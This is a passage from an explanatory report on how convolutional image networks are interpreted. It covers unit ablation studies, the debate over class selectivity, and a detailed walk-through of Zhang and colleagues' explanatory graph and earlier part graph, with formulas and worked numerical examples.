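The other classes behave similarly. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors break scene recognition into simpler sub-problems.

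The ranking is based only on damage, so the most important units could have matched no concept at all. Bau and colleagues compared each unit's IoU with the number of classes for which it was among the four most important. Units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none. One plausible reason is that snow and trees help to identify many scenes and have names, while a unit that serves a single scene may respond to a combination that has no name.

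Adversarial attacks provide some independent support, because the attack method used neither the labels nor the ranking. Such an attack changes a picture too slightly for people to notice but makes the network misclassify it. The researchers attacked a ski-resort picture until the network classified it as a bedroom. Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, sofas and people's heads in places where there were none. Over 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those the ranking had marked as important to the true class and the false one.

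### Why average accuracy hides the damage

Removing twenty units left the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts, but its accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.7 points. Each class makes up one 365th of that average, so failing completely on one class can lower it by at most 0.27 points. The drop was larger, so the units must also have helped the network recognise other scenes.

An earlier dispute over selective units turned largely on this arithmetic. Morcos and colleagues had asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

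$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}},$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation for all the other classes. A value of 0 means that the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one.

They then removed units from a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 collection, and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Selectivity hardly predicted the damage. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing selective units did less harm than removing others, mainly in the early layers.

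Morcos and colleagues also had other reasons to doubt that selective units are useful. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels depended more on individual units than networks that had learned real patterns did. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Batch normalization, which helps training, reduced class selectivity. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them could be misleading.

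Zhou and colleagues replied in their 2018 ablation study by looking at each class separately. One unit in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit on its own lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

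Both sets of results can be right. Suppose, for example, that a waterfall unit matters to only one class, while a tree unit matters a little to 100 of the 365 classes.

| | Waterfall unit | Tree unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation for its strongest class | 9 | 5 |
| Mean activation for the other classes | 1 | 3 |
| Class selectivity | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Damage when removed | 50 points in 1 class | 2 points in each of 100 classes |
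| Drop in accuracy over all classes | 0.14 points | 0.55 points |

The less selective unit is four times as important as the waterfall unit when measured by overall accuracy, but the waterfall unit is 25 times as important when measured by the class that suffers most. Zhou and colleagues found the same reversal in real networks. Removing selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but more damage to the class that suffered most.

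The tree unit also shows why the dispute has limited bearing on network dissection. It has low class selectivity because trees appear in many kinds of scene, but it could still respond only to trees. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as trees, and that their results might not carry over to such features.

When a unit is removed, the damage to the worst-hit of the 365 classes will look large partly by chance, especially with only 200 test pictures per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on randomly rotated axes, removing one random direction at a time. This did less damage to the worst-hit classes than removing single units did, so chance can't explain all of the damage from removing units.

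They also removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of units at random made almost no difference. Freiesleben's figure of 8% therefore understates how much a class depends on a group of units.

In the 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, using only the unit's IoU scores for Broden's concepts. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of the units. Measures calculated from the classes themselves did no better, at about 38%. Network dissection's description of what a unit responds to is thus a fairly good guide to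 which classes depend on the unit.

Freiesleben gives another reason to doubt that selective units matter. He cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos in which discouraging class selectivity during training could improve a network's performance, while encouraging it made performance worse. This is evidence that a network doesn't need class-selective units to do well, but only weak evidence on whether a network that has already developed such units uses them.

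*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still measures a neuron's importance by overall accuracy. It removes neurons one at a time and calls those that most affect accuracy on the test set critical. This ranking will tend to miss a neuron that only one class depends on. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) had already found that some units mattered to most classes, some only to particular classes and some to none.

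### Removing trees and adding doors

A tree unit in a classifier becomes active because there is a tree in the picture. In a generator, units are active before the picture exists, so any unit connected with trees must be helping to draw them, not detecting them. Researchers can therefore test its role by looking at the picture the generator produces.

In 2018, Bau and colleagues examined generators, which turn a list of random numbers into a photograph-like scene, so the order of concepts differs from a classifier's. In a generator of living rooms, almost no first-layer units matched an object. Units in the middle layers matched objects and parts, and units in the late layers matched materials, edges and colours.

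In the main removal test, reported in 2020, the researchers used a generator of church scenes. They ranked the 512 units of one middle layer by their IoU with trees, removed the top 20 and generated 10,000 pictures. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Other objects, such as buildings, stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

This test comes closer than the ski-resort study to what Freiesleben asked for, because the researchers chose the units by their label and then measured the effect on what the label named. It has two weaknesses. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help produce trees. The same segmentation network labelled the units and counted the tree pixels, so if it mistook bushes for trees, the mistake would affect both steps.

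Bau and colleagues also forced 20 door units on at chosen places in the church scenes. Doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited their surroundings, and the effect was strongest where there was already a window. Producing a door on a tree or in the sky was nearly impossible. Activating the door units is therefore not enough to draw a door. Later layers combine the units' output with information about the surroundings, but the 2018 paper does not establish how those layers suppress a door in the sky.

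The 2018 study combines removal and insertion in one number, the average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on a concept $c$:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)].$$

Here $x_i$ is the picture with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the picture with them set to zero, $s_c$ marks the pixels where the segmentation network finds the concept, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many pictures and positions. If the units do not affect trees, the two averages are the same and the effect is zero. Trying every set of units would take too long, so the researchers gave each unit an adjustable degree of intervention between 0 and 1. They searched for the settings with the largest effect, with a penalty that kept the set small.

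In a generator of conference rooms, removing 20 units chosen in this way erased most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. A simpler explanation may be that removing 20 units left most of the chair units working. In their generator of living rooms, 65 of the 512 units in one layer matched sofas, and chairs may be spread as widely in conference rooms. Removing larger groups of units would help decide between the two explanations.

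For newer generators, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) chooses units without using masks. It records each unit's response throughout the generation of a picture, once with a prompt that names the concept and once with an empty prompt, and averages each response over many random starts. The method counts a unit as responsive to the concept if its two average responses are not significantly correlated. It could also select units for things that usually accompany the concept, such as grass in pictures of cows.

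### What removing a unit can't prove

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for studying networks from the inside, warns that setting a unit to zero can cause disruptions that never occur in normal operation, as well as removing the unit's information. Alternatives are to set the unit to its average value or to a value it had for some other input. However, in the CIFAR-10 networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, replacing units with their averages did more damage than zeroing them. This is possibly because a unit for something rare is normally inactive at most positions, so constant low activity is more unusual for it than no activity.

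*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a paper on language models, proposes that removing a concept should ideally harm the model's performance on that concept and leave everything else unchanged. Because a unit can serve several concepts, the paper's experiments also suppress only the range of activation values linked to one of them. In the ski-resort study, zeroing a unit removed its responses at every level of activity, so the damage may have come partly from losing weak responses to something other than snow.

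An active unit can also lower the score of an answer. In the invented classifier from the start of this report, the wheel unit has a weight of −0.3 for "horse", so a total activation of 10 would lower the horse score by 3. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each unit of a ResNet50 raises or lowers the score of the network's top answer for a given picture. The contributions in a layer add up to that score. In every layer, the contributions were concentrated in fewer units than the activations were, so many active units made little difference to the answer.

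Melander and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units whose contributions tended to occur together, and removed the units with the largest weights in the group that best matched a class. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the units, chosen from the two best-matching groups, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they could disable a class by removing fewer units when they applied the method to contributions than when they applied it to activations. The method also worked on a vision transformer, a type of network without convolutions, though less well.

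*What is Missing?* (2026) describes networks with neurons that activate when a concept is absent and are inhibited when it is present. In one test, inserting a coloured patch into a picture of a malignant skin lesion made the inhibition markedly stronger. Network dissection would give such a neuron a label other than "patch", or none, because the neuron's mask and the patch hardly overlap.

None of this shows that a unit affects the answer through the concept in its label. Removing the snow unit makes the network worse at recognising ski resorts, but removing a unit for large white surfaces would have the same effect. To rule that out, researchers have to change the snow as well as the unit. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to label neurons, changes the picture. When an image-editing model removed the volcano or the steam train from a photograph, the ResNet50 neurons with those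 labels almost stopped responding. This supports the labels, but it doesn't show what the network does with the neurons.

The two kinds of test could be combined by removing the snow from ski-resort photographs, measuring how far the score falls, and then repeating this with the snow unit switched off. If the unit carries the information about snow, removing the snow should lower the score much less the second time. If the score falls just as far, the information must reach the output through other units.

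*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) shows why such a test is worth running. The researchers identified 36 neurons in an image-reconstruction network that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy noise familiar from radar images. They then restored the activity of those neurons alone and compared the result with six control sets. The reconstruction didn't improve, so correcting the neurons that tracked the noise was not enough to repair its effects.

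Dreyer and colleagues calculated which labelled neurons of the ResNet50 mattered for the class "ox" and found neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people alongside those for horns and fur. In each of 26 other ImageNet classes they examined, some neurons for background or misleading concepts also mattered, such as snow for "shovel".

They then generated pictures that contained the ox background without an ox. When a picture contained only one of the three background concepts, the network gave a randomly chosen photograph of a real ox a higher ox score more than 98% of the time. With all three concepts together, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The background neurons do contribute to the answer, but it takes several of them to make "ox" one of the network's top answers when no ox is present.

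## How is an explanatory graph built from a network?

For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues traced links between whole units. The explanatory graph instead links the separate parts that one unit may respond to, such as the head and the neck in Zhang and colleagues' horse example.

Network dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a filter's activations, which is about one position per picture in a layer with 14-by-14 feature maps, so it can miss parts that activate the filter less strongly. If a filter usually reaches 9 on heads and 5 on necks, nearly all the positions above the threshold will lie on heads, and "head" will seem to describe the filter completely. Zhang and colleagues wanted to account for the weaker activations too. They also wanted to learn, from pictures without part labels, which patterns occur together and where they lie relative to each other.

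### Telling parts from noise

A filter's feature map for a photograph of a horse may have several peaks, positions where the activation is higher than at the surrounding positions. One peak may lie on the horse's head, another on its neck and a third on a fence post. The map alone doesn't show which peaks lie on the horse.

Zhang and colleagues separate peaks that mark a real part of the object from peaks that come from noise by assuming that other filters will also respond to a real part or its surroundings. The peaks of those filters would lie at about the same displacement from the first peak in every picture, while a noise peak would have no other peaks at a regular displacement from it.

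The following positions are invented and are given in pixels from the left and top edges of the picture. A pattern in an upper layer marks the horse's face, and a filter in the layer below has two peaks in each of three photographs.

| Photograph | Face | First peak | First peak relative to the face | Second peak | Second peak relative to the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (110, 70) | (100, 40) | (−10, −30) | (40, 200) | (−70, 130) |
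| 2 | (60, 90) | (52, 59) | (−8, −31) | (180, 150) | (120, 60) |
| 3 | (150, 50) | (139, 21) | (−11, −29) | (90, 30) | (−60, −20) |

The face is in a different place in each picture, but the first peak is always about 10 pixels to its left and 30 above it, as an ear might be. The second peak has no consistent position relative to the face, so the method would treat it as noise.

This assumption can lead the method to miss real parts or accept false ones. A horse's tail or foreleg moves a lot relative to the rest of its body, so it may look like noise. Stable displacement is evidence that two patterns belong together, but it doesn't show that both belong to the animal. A saddle keeps its place on the horse's back, for example, so the method could accept it as part of the horse.

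Textures such as grass usually have no fixed position. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) say in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, a longer account of the method, that the graph ignores activations from textures, and they concede that texture patterns within a filter are still hard to separate. The graph therefore leaves out much of what network dissection finds in lower layers, where colours and textures dominate. The researchers build their graphs mainly from high layers, which respond to larger parts.

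### Nodes, edges and layers

The graph has one layer for each convolutional layer the researchers select. Each node stands for one part pattern of one filter, so a filter with a head pattern and a neck pattern has at least two nodes. An edge connects a node to one in the next selected layer up and records the usual displacement between them.

Each node has a prior position, $\mu_V$, which describes where its pattern usually lies, and an inferred position, $p_V$, which the method computes for each image. Because feature maps in different layers have different sizes, the method converts all positions to image coordinates before comparing them.

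The model also needs two kinds of artificial node. Each filter has a noise node, $V_{\text{none}}$, to account for activations that fit no part pattern. Nodes in the top layer have no real nodes above them, so they connect to a dummy node, $V_{\text{dummy}}$, whose position is always zero.

Because the dummy never moves, a top-layer node has the same expected position in every picture. This can work only if the object appears in roughly the same place each time, so the researchers crop each picture to a box around the animal. Even so, a horse facing left and a horse facing right would probably need separate top-layer nodes for their heads. Lower nodes are more flexible because their expected positions shift with the nodes above them.

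### Activations as counts

The model treats a feature map as a scatter of points over the picture, with more points where the filter is more active. The number of points at position $x$ is

$$F(x) = \beta \cdot \max\{f_x, 0\},$$

where $f_x$ is the normalised activation and $\beta$ is a constant, which the researchers set to 1. An activation of 4 counts as four points, and a negative value counts as none.

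Each point must have come from one of the filter's part patterns or from noise, but nobody knows which. A mixture model handles this by adding up the probabilities of all the possible sources. If $\Omega_d$ is the set of nodes for filter $d$, and $N$ is their number, the probability of a point at position $p_x$ is

$$P(p_x) = \sum_{V \in \Omega_d \cup \{V_{\text{none}}\}} \frac{1}{N+1}\, P(p_x \mid V).$$

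With 20 part patterns and the noise node, each source has a weight of 1/21. The probability of the layer's whole output $X$ multiplies this quantity over all positions and filters, once for every point:

$$P(X) = \prod_x P(p_x)^{F(x)}.$$

A position with an activation of 4 therefore counts four times as much in the logarithm of the result as a position with an activation of 1. A position with no activity has an exponent of zero, so it doesn't affect the result. The model has to account for the positions where the filter is active, but it is not directly penalised for predicting activity where there is none.

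The equal weights are a simplification. An ordinary mixture model would learn that some sources produce more points than others, but here a pattern that occurs in every horse has the same weight as one that occurs in a few. The researchers also choose $N$ in advance and use the same $N$ for every filter in a layer, so the method doesn't answer their question of how many patterns each filter holds. A filter that responds only to eyes still gets 20 nodes, some of which may nearly duplicate each other or fit almost nothing.

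### Where a node should be

The remaining piece is $P(p_x \mid V)$, the probability that pattern $V$ produces a point at a certain place. Each node is linked to a set $E_V$ of $M$ nodes in the layer above, and each of those gives a prediction. If an upper node $V'$ has the prior position $\mu_{V'}$ and turns up at $p_{V'}$ in this picture, then $V$ should lie at

$$\mu_{V' \to V} = \mu_V - \mu_{V'} + p_{V'}.$$

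In words, the method takes the usual displacement between the two nodes and adds it to the place where it found the upper one. It then puts a Gaussian, or bell curve, around the predicted position, so that the probability falls smoothly with distance. The predictions from all $M$ upper nodes combine as

$$P(p_x \mid V) = \gamma \prod_{V' \in E_V} \mathcal{N}\big(p_x \mid \mu_{V' \to V},\, \sigma_{V'}^2\big)^{1/M}.$$

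Here $\sigma_{V'}$ is the spread of the bell curve, which the researchers estimate from the pictures, and $\gamma$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to roughly 1.

Zhang and colleagues show that the product is proportional to a single Gaussian, centred on an average of the predictions that gives more weight to the more precise ones. The exponent $1/M$ stops the spread from shrinking as the number of upper nodes grows. Without it, fifteen predictions with a spread of 10 pixels each would combine into a Gaussian with a spread of only 2.6 pixels. That would treat the upper nodes as independent evidence, although many of them respond to neighbouring pieces of the same head.

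For the noise node, the formula is $\gamma\tau$, with $\tau = 0.1$. This value is the same everywhere in the picture, so noise is the more likely source of a point wherever the bell curves of all the filter's part patterns are below $\tau$. The distance at which a curve drops below $\tau$ depends on the unit used for positions. If positions are fractions of the width of a 224-pixel picture, a curve with a spread of 10 pixels drops below 0.1 about 37 pixels from its centre.

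### Placing one node

For a new picture, the method has to decide where each pattern lies. It gives every position $x$ in the filter's feature map a score,

$$S_{V \to x} = F(x)\, P(p_x \mid V),$$

and assigns the node to the position with the highest one. A good position has to combine strong activity with a location that fits the nodes above.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a node has two upper neighbours.

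| | Prior position | Position in this picture | Predicted position of the lower node |
|---|---|---|---|
| First upper node | (100, 60) | (110, 70) | (130, 90) |
| Second upper node | (140, 90) | (150, 100) | (130, 90) |
| Lower node | (120, 80) | to be found | |

Both upper patterns lie 10 pixels further right and 10 pixels further down than usual, so the lower one should have shifted by the same amount, from (120, 80) to (130, 90). The spread is 10 pixels. The filter's feature map has a peak of 4 at (132, 91) and a stronger peak of 6 at (40, 200).

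The bell curve's height at a distance $r$ from its centre is proportional to $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$, and all other factors are the same for both peaks. The squared distance $r^2$ is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ for the nearer peak and $90^2 + 110^2 = 20{,}200$ for the farther one.

| Peak | Activation | Distance from (130, 90) | Height of the curve | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (132, 91) | 4 | 2.2 pixels | exp(−0.025) = 0.975 | 3.90 |
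| (40, 200) | 6 | 142 pixels | exp(−101) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The weaker peak scores almost 5 × 10⁴³ times higher than the stronger one. A method that located the filter's part at its highest activation would have chosen the stronger peak. That peak, at (40, 200), is so far from the expected position that the model would assign its activity to noise or to another of the filter's nodes.

Activation strength still matters among peaks near the right place. In this example, a peak of 6 would be chosen over the peak of 4 if it lay within about 9 pixels of (130, 90). At 30 pixels, a peak would need an activation of about 350 to be chosen. The spread therefore determines how much location counts against activation, and a node with a large spread behaves more like a plain search for the highest activation.

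The upper nodes may also predict different positions. If the second one had been found at (170, 100), it would have predicted (150, 90) instead of (130, 90), and the combined curve would be centred between the two predictions, at (140, 90). The peak at (132, 91) would still be chosen, but its relative score would drop from 3.90 to 1.75, partly because it is farther from the centre and partly because the difference between the predictions lowers the whole curve. A low score can thus mean that the upper patterns aren't in their usual arrangement, for example because the horse has turned its head.

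The rule gives a position to every node whose filter is active anywhere, even if the part isn't visible, so a separate score cut-off is needed to decide which nodes count as present. Zhang and Zhu compare the graph to a dictionary, since each picture triggers only a small subset of the entries. The rule also allows two nodes of the same filter to take the same peak.

A node is defined only by its filter and its position relative to other nodes, and the method does not compare what the image patches look like. If one filter responded to two different things in the same place, such as a buckle on some horses and a dark patch of hide on others, both would be assigned to the same node. PURE, which splits a unit according to which units in the layer below activated it, might separate them. But PURE would have more trouble than the graph in separating a head from a neck if both activated the filter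 through the same lower units.

### Learning from the top down

So far, the example has taken the prior positions and the edges as known. The method has to learn both from the training pictures.

The method builds the graph from the network's top layer down, the reverse of the order in which the network computes. Patterns in high layers are large and distinctive, so they can serve as landmarks for the small, simple shapes in lower layers. A short curve could belong to an ear, a hoof or the background, but its position relative to a face may show which.

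For each layer $L$, the method seeks the prior positions and edges, together written $\theta_L$, that make the feature maps of all the training pictures as probable as possible, given the positions $R_{L+1}$ that it has already found for the nodes above:

$$\max_{\theta_L} \prod_I P\big(X_L^I \mid R_{L+1}^I, \theta_L\big).$$

Each node starts with a random prior position and a single edge to the dummy. The method then runs 20 rounds similar to expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure that alternates between assigning data to sources and adjusting the sources.

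In each round, the method first divides every activation among the filter's nodes according to how well it fits each node's expected position. For example, the earlier activation of 4 at (132, 91) could be shared with a second node of the same filter that has an expected position of (150, 90) and the same spread. The two nodes' curves have relative heights of 0.975 and 0.197 at (132, 91), so, ignoring noise, the first node gets 83% of the activation and the second gets 17%.

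Next, the method moves each prior position. With the derivative worked out for Gaussians, the update is

$$\mu_V \leftarrow \mu_V + \eta \sum_{I,\,x} P(V \mid p_x)\, F(x)\, \frac{p_x - m_V^I}{\sigma_V^2}.$$

The sum runs over all positions in all pictures. $P(V \mid p_x)$ is the node's share of the activation, $m_V^I$ is the node's expected position in picture $I$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Every activation shifts the prior position towards itself, more strongly if the activation is large and the node has a large share of it. The prior position moves left if the pattern lies 5 pixels to the left of its expected position in most pictures, but stays where it is if the errors point in all directions and cancel.

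Finally, the method chooses new edges for each node by selecting the $M$ upper nodes that make the feature maps most probable. A node in the second-highest layer of the VGG-16 graph has 10,240 candidates above it, which allow about 10⁴⁸ different sets of fifteen. That is too many to test, so the method chooses greedily, taking the best option at each step without revisiting earlier choices. The face pattern in the first table would be a good choice for an ear node, because it predicts the ear's position to within a few pixels. An upper pattern that moved independently of the ear would predict a different wrong place in each picture, so choosing it would not make the feature maps more probable.

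After the last round, the method places the layer's nodes in every picture and moves down to the next layer. It does not revise the layers above, so a badly positioned pattern at the top can lead to badly positioned nodes below it. As in most uses of EM, different random starting positions can also lead to different solutions, so two runs on the same network may produce different graphs.

### What an edge records

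This procedure doesn't use the weights that connect one filter to another. An edge between an ear node and a face node means that the two patterns keep their arrangement across pictures, not that the face filter takes input from the ear filter. Some edges in the VGG-16 graph skip the eleventh convolutional layer, because the researchers selected only the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth.

Zhang and colleagues describe patterns in lower layers as components of patterns in higher ones. This is a reasonable description of the horse, since ears are parts of heads, but it is less well supported as a claim about the network, which may recognise the head mainly by its outline without using the ear filter at that point. The switching-off experiments in the previous section address this question for whole units. A similar test for graph edges would switch off the activations assigned to the ear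 node and measure whether the face node's activations fall.

Newer methods also build graphs across layers, but they define the links differently. Mu and colleagues link concepts whose scores are correlated, and found that the links lead increasingly to high-level concepts in deeper layers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) follows strongly connected neurons through the layers to build a separate circuit for each query. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) traces how "red" in a low layer contributes to "bird chest" in a higher one and helps a network identify a house finch in a picture that is mostly grey background. An explanatory graph could include that red only if it kept a steady position on the bird, because the graph has no nodes for colours themselves.

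### How large the graph gets

The researchers built graphs for a VGG-16, for ResNets with 50 and 152 layers, and for the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. They gave each node $M = 15$ edges to the layer above and ran 20 rounds of learning per layer. In the VGG-16, they set 40 patterns for each filter in the two lower selected layers and 20 for each filter in the two upper ones.

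These settings determine the size of the graph. Each of the four VGG-16 layers has 512 filters, so the lower two layers have 512 × 40 = 20,480 nodes each and the upper two have 512 × 20 = 10,240 each. Each of the 51,200 nodes below the top layer has 15 edges, so the graph has 51,200 × 15 = 768,000 edges. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the settings for both kinds of network.

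| Network | Filters in the selected layers, lowest first | Patterns per filter | Nodes | Edges, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 512, 512, 512, 512 | 40, 40, 20, 20 | 61,440 | 768,000 |
| ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 | 128, 256, 512 | 40, 20, 10 | 15,360 | 153,600 |

For one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same four layers of VGG-16 produce about a million activations. The graph has one node for every 16 of these activations, but it is still far too large to read as a diagram. When the researchers drew it, they showed only 1% of the nodes and 10% of those nodes' edges.

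The graph also has many nodes relative to the size of the maps. A top-layer filter has 20 nodes for 14 × 14 = 196 positions, or about one for every ten. Top-layer nodes have fixed expected positions, so a filter that responds to a single part could use many of its nodes for the different places where that part appears in the frame, and the graph would then list the same kind of part many times.

Each graph describes a specialised version of the network. The researchers took a VGG-16 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then trained all its convolutional layers further on cropped pictures of one animal category, so that it learned to tell that animal from background. They did this for 37 animal categories. A graph of horse parts from such a network doesn't show how the original classifier represented horses, because the extra training may have altered the filters. The graph also covers only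 one kind of animal, which makes it easier for a filter's patterns to keep a consistent arrangement. In a network for many classes, the same filter might respond to a horse's head and to the front of a car.

### The part graph of 2016

The explanatory graph grew out of a method that, unlike it, needed part labels. In *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2016) wanted to teach a network about a new part from a few examples. Their motivating example was a robot that has to grasp a cup by its handle, when its users have no time to label hundreds of handles. They reasoned that a network trained to recognise whole objects probably already responds to pieces of the handle, so a few labels should be enough to find the right activations.

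Their graph is an And-Or graph, in which OR nodes list alternatives and AND nodes list components that belong together. It has four layers, which for a sheep's head are as follows.

| Layer | Kind of node | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part | OR | The sheep's head, in any of its appearances |
| Template | AND | A black head from the front, or a white head from the side |
| Latent pattern | OR | A corner of the nose, or the neck next to the head |
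| Activation | End point | One position in one filter's feature map |

A person draws a box around the part on 3 to 12 animals and sorts the boxes into templates, usually three. These labels supply the upper two layers, and the method finds the latent patterns itself. Each latent pattern belongs to one filter and has an ideal position in the picture, surrounded by a 75-by-75-pixel square. In a new picture, the method picks the best-scoring activation inside that square.

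The score adds a reward for strong activity and subtracts two penalties, one for distance from the ideal position and one for departing from the usual displacement to other patterns. For the second penalty, the method uses the 15 nearest patterns in the layer above. The later model has much the same form. The logarithm of its placement score is

$$\ln S_{V \to x} = \ln F(x) - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

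where $r$ is the distance from the expected position, so it too sets activity against a penalty for being out of place. The 2016 graph has hand-set weights for these terms, and the 2018 graph estimates the spread from the data.

The method then locates the part from the chosen patterns. Each pattern has a usual displacement from the part's centre, and the method selects the centre that best fits the positions of all the patterns. The penalty for a mismatch stops growing at 37 pixels, so a few badly placed patterns can't shift the estimate far.

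To choose the patterns, the method lists every combination of filter and ideal position in the last nine convolutional layers of VGG-16 and scores each in two ways. On the labelled pictures, a pattern scores well if it is active, stays in place and points to the labelled box. On all pictures of the animal, labelled or not, it scores well if it is often active, moves little and lies close to the part. The method keeps the patterns with the highest total scores. On average it kept 4,576 patterns per template, or about 13,700 for one part, and each pattern had 136 candidate activations.

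Zhang and colleagues tested these graphs on six animals from the Pascal collection, with pictures cropped to the animal. A prediction counted as correct if the predicted centre lay inside the true box. They compared the graphs with Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector of the time, which they trained first on whole animals and then on the same few part labels.

| Part | Labels | Part graph | Fast R-CNN |
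|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 73.0% | 32.7% |
| Head | 12 | 75.1% | 54.5% |
| Torso | 3 | 87.7% | 66.9% |
| Torso | 12 | 88.5% | 78.4% |

Quadrupling the number of labels improved the graph by only 2.1 points on heads and 0.8 on torsos, while the detector gained 21.8 and 11.5. This fits the researchers' idea that the network had already learned the patterns and the labels were needed only to identify them. The graph's lead over the detector was smaller when the size of the box counted as well as its centre. With 12 labels, the graph found a box that overlapped the true one by at least half for 34.6% of heads, against 31.3% for the detector. The graph gives every box for a template the same size, so it is bound to do worse on this measure.

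### Doing without part labels

The 2016 method finds only patterns that lie near a labelled part. To cover legs as well as heads, a person has to label some legs and grow another graph. The method therefore can't give a general description of what a filter represents. A filter that responds to both heads and necks would appear in the head graph as a head pattern, or as a neck pattern that helps to locate the head, depending on which patterns scored best.

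Zhang and colleagues used agreement between layers instead of labels. A pattern no longer has to match a box drawn by a person, but it must keep its position relative to patterns in the layer above.

| | Part graph, 2016 | Explanatory graph, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for finding patterns | 3 to 12 boxes per part | None |
| Coverage | One chosen part at a time | All filters in the selected layers |
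| Upper neighbours of a pattern | The 15 nearest | 15 chosen for how well they predict its position |
| Activity that fits no pattern | Left out | Assigned to a noise node |

The choice of neighbours matters because the nearest pattern isn't always the best guide to a pattern's position. When a horse lowers its head, its lower jaw moves with its ears, even though the jaw may be closer to the chest. A method that selects neighbours by fit can learn this from the pictures.

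Because the model treats a filter's activity as a mixture of its nodes and a noise node, a peak that one node explains well contributes little to the others. In 2016, the researchers had to prevent duplicates with a separate rule that kept only the best of several patterns lying close together in the same feature map.

The drawback is that the nodes have no names. A person can look at the image patches where a node was placed and recognise an ear, but the graph stores only a filter, a prior position and a list of edges for each node. To connect the nodes to words, the researchers added an And-Or graph like the earlier one on top and used three labelled heads per animal to select the nodes that belong to the head. The patterns found without labels located parts slightly better than those of the 2016 method.

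## Do the graph's nodes and links match real object parts?

Three labelled heads per animal are enough to name some of the nodes, but not to show what the other nodes respond to. A node could land on the ear in every photograph, or on whatever tends to be near the top of the frame. To find out, Zhang and colleagues ran three experiments, in which they looked at what the nodes had picked out, measured how consistent the nodes were on photographs of birds, and used them to find animals' heads.

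The photographs cover 37 animal categories, of which 30 come from ImageNet, six from Pascal and one from CUB, whose birds count as a single category. The ImageNet categories already include birds and the six Pascal animals, so the tests involve 30 kinds of animal. The researchers chose animals because their bodies bend, which makes parts harder to find. However, every picture is cropped to a box around the animal, which makes parts easier to find because heads then tend to appear in similar places.

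### Looking at what the nodes pick out

For each node, the researchers cut out 70-by-70-pixel patches at the positions assigned to it and displayed the highest-scoring ones. A node's patches mostly show the same part of the animal. Because these are each node's best cases, they can't show how often a node marks the wrong part.

The researchers also drew heat maps of the better-scoring half of the nodes in each layer and compared them with Grad-CAM, a common method that uses gradients to mark the regions behind a prediction. Grad-CAM concentrated on the most distinctive parts, while the nodes were spread fairly evenly over the whole animal. An even spread is more useful for listing the animal's parts than for finding which part decided the prediction.

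A third display comes closer to a test. The researchers kept the best-scoring tenth of the nodes, set all activations not belonging to them to zero, and gave one layer's feature maps to a second network that turns feature maps back into pictures. In a VGG-16, that layer has 20,480 nodes and about 401,000 activations. If the tenth applies to each layer separately, at most 2,048 activations were kept, or about one in 200. The pictures still showed the animal, but the background and finer details were gone.

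That is a lot to recover from so little, but some of it may come from the second network, which has learned what pictures generally look like and can fill gaps plausibly. Zhang and colleagues concede that the graph keeps only the major part patterns and loses information, and they call it a rough representation "rather than an accurate reconstruction of the CNN knowledge".

### Do raters see one part or several?

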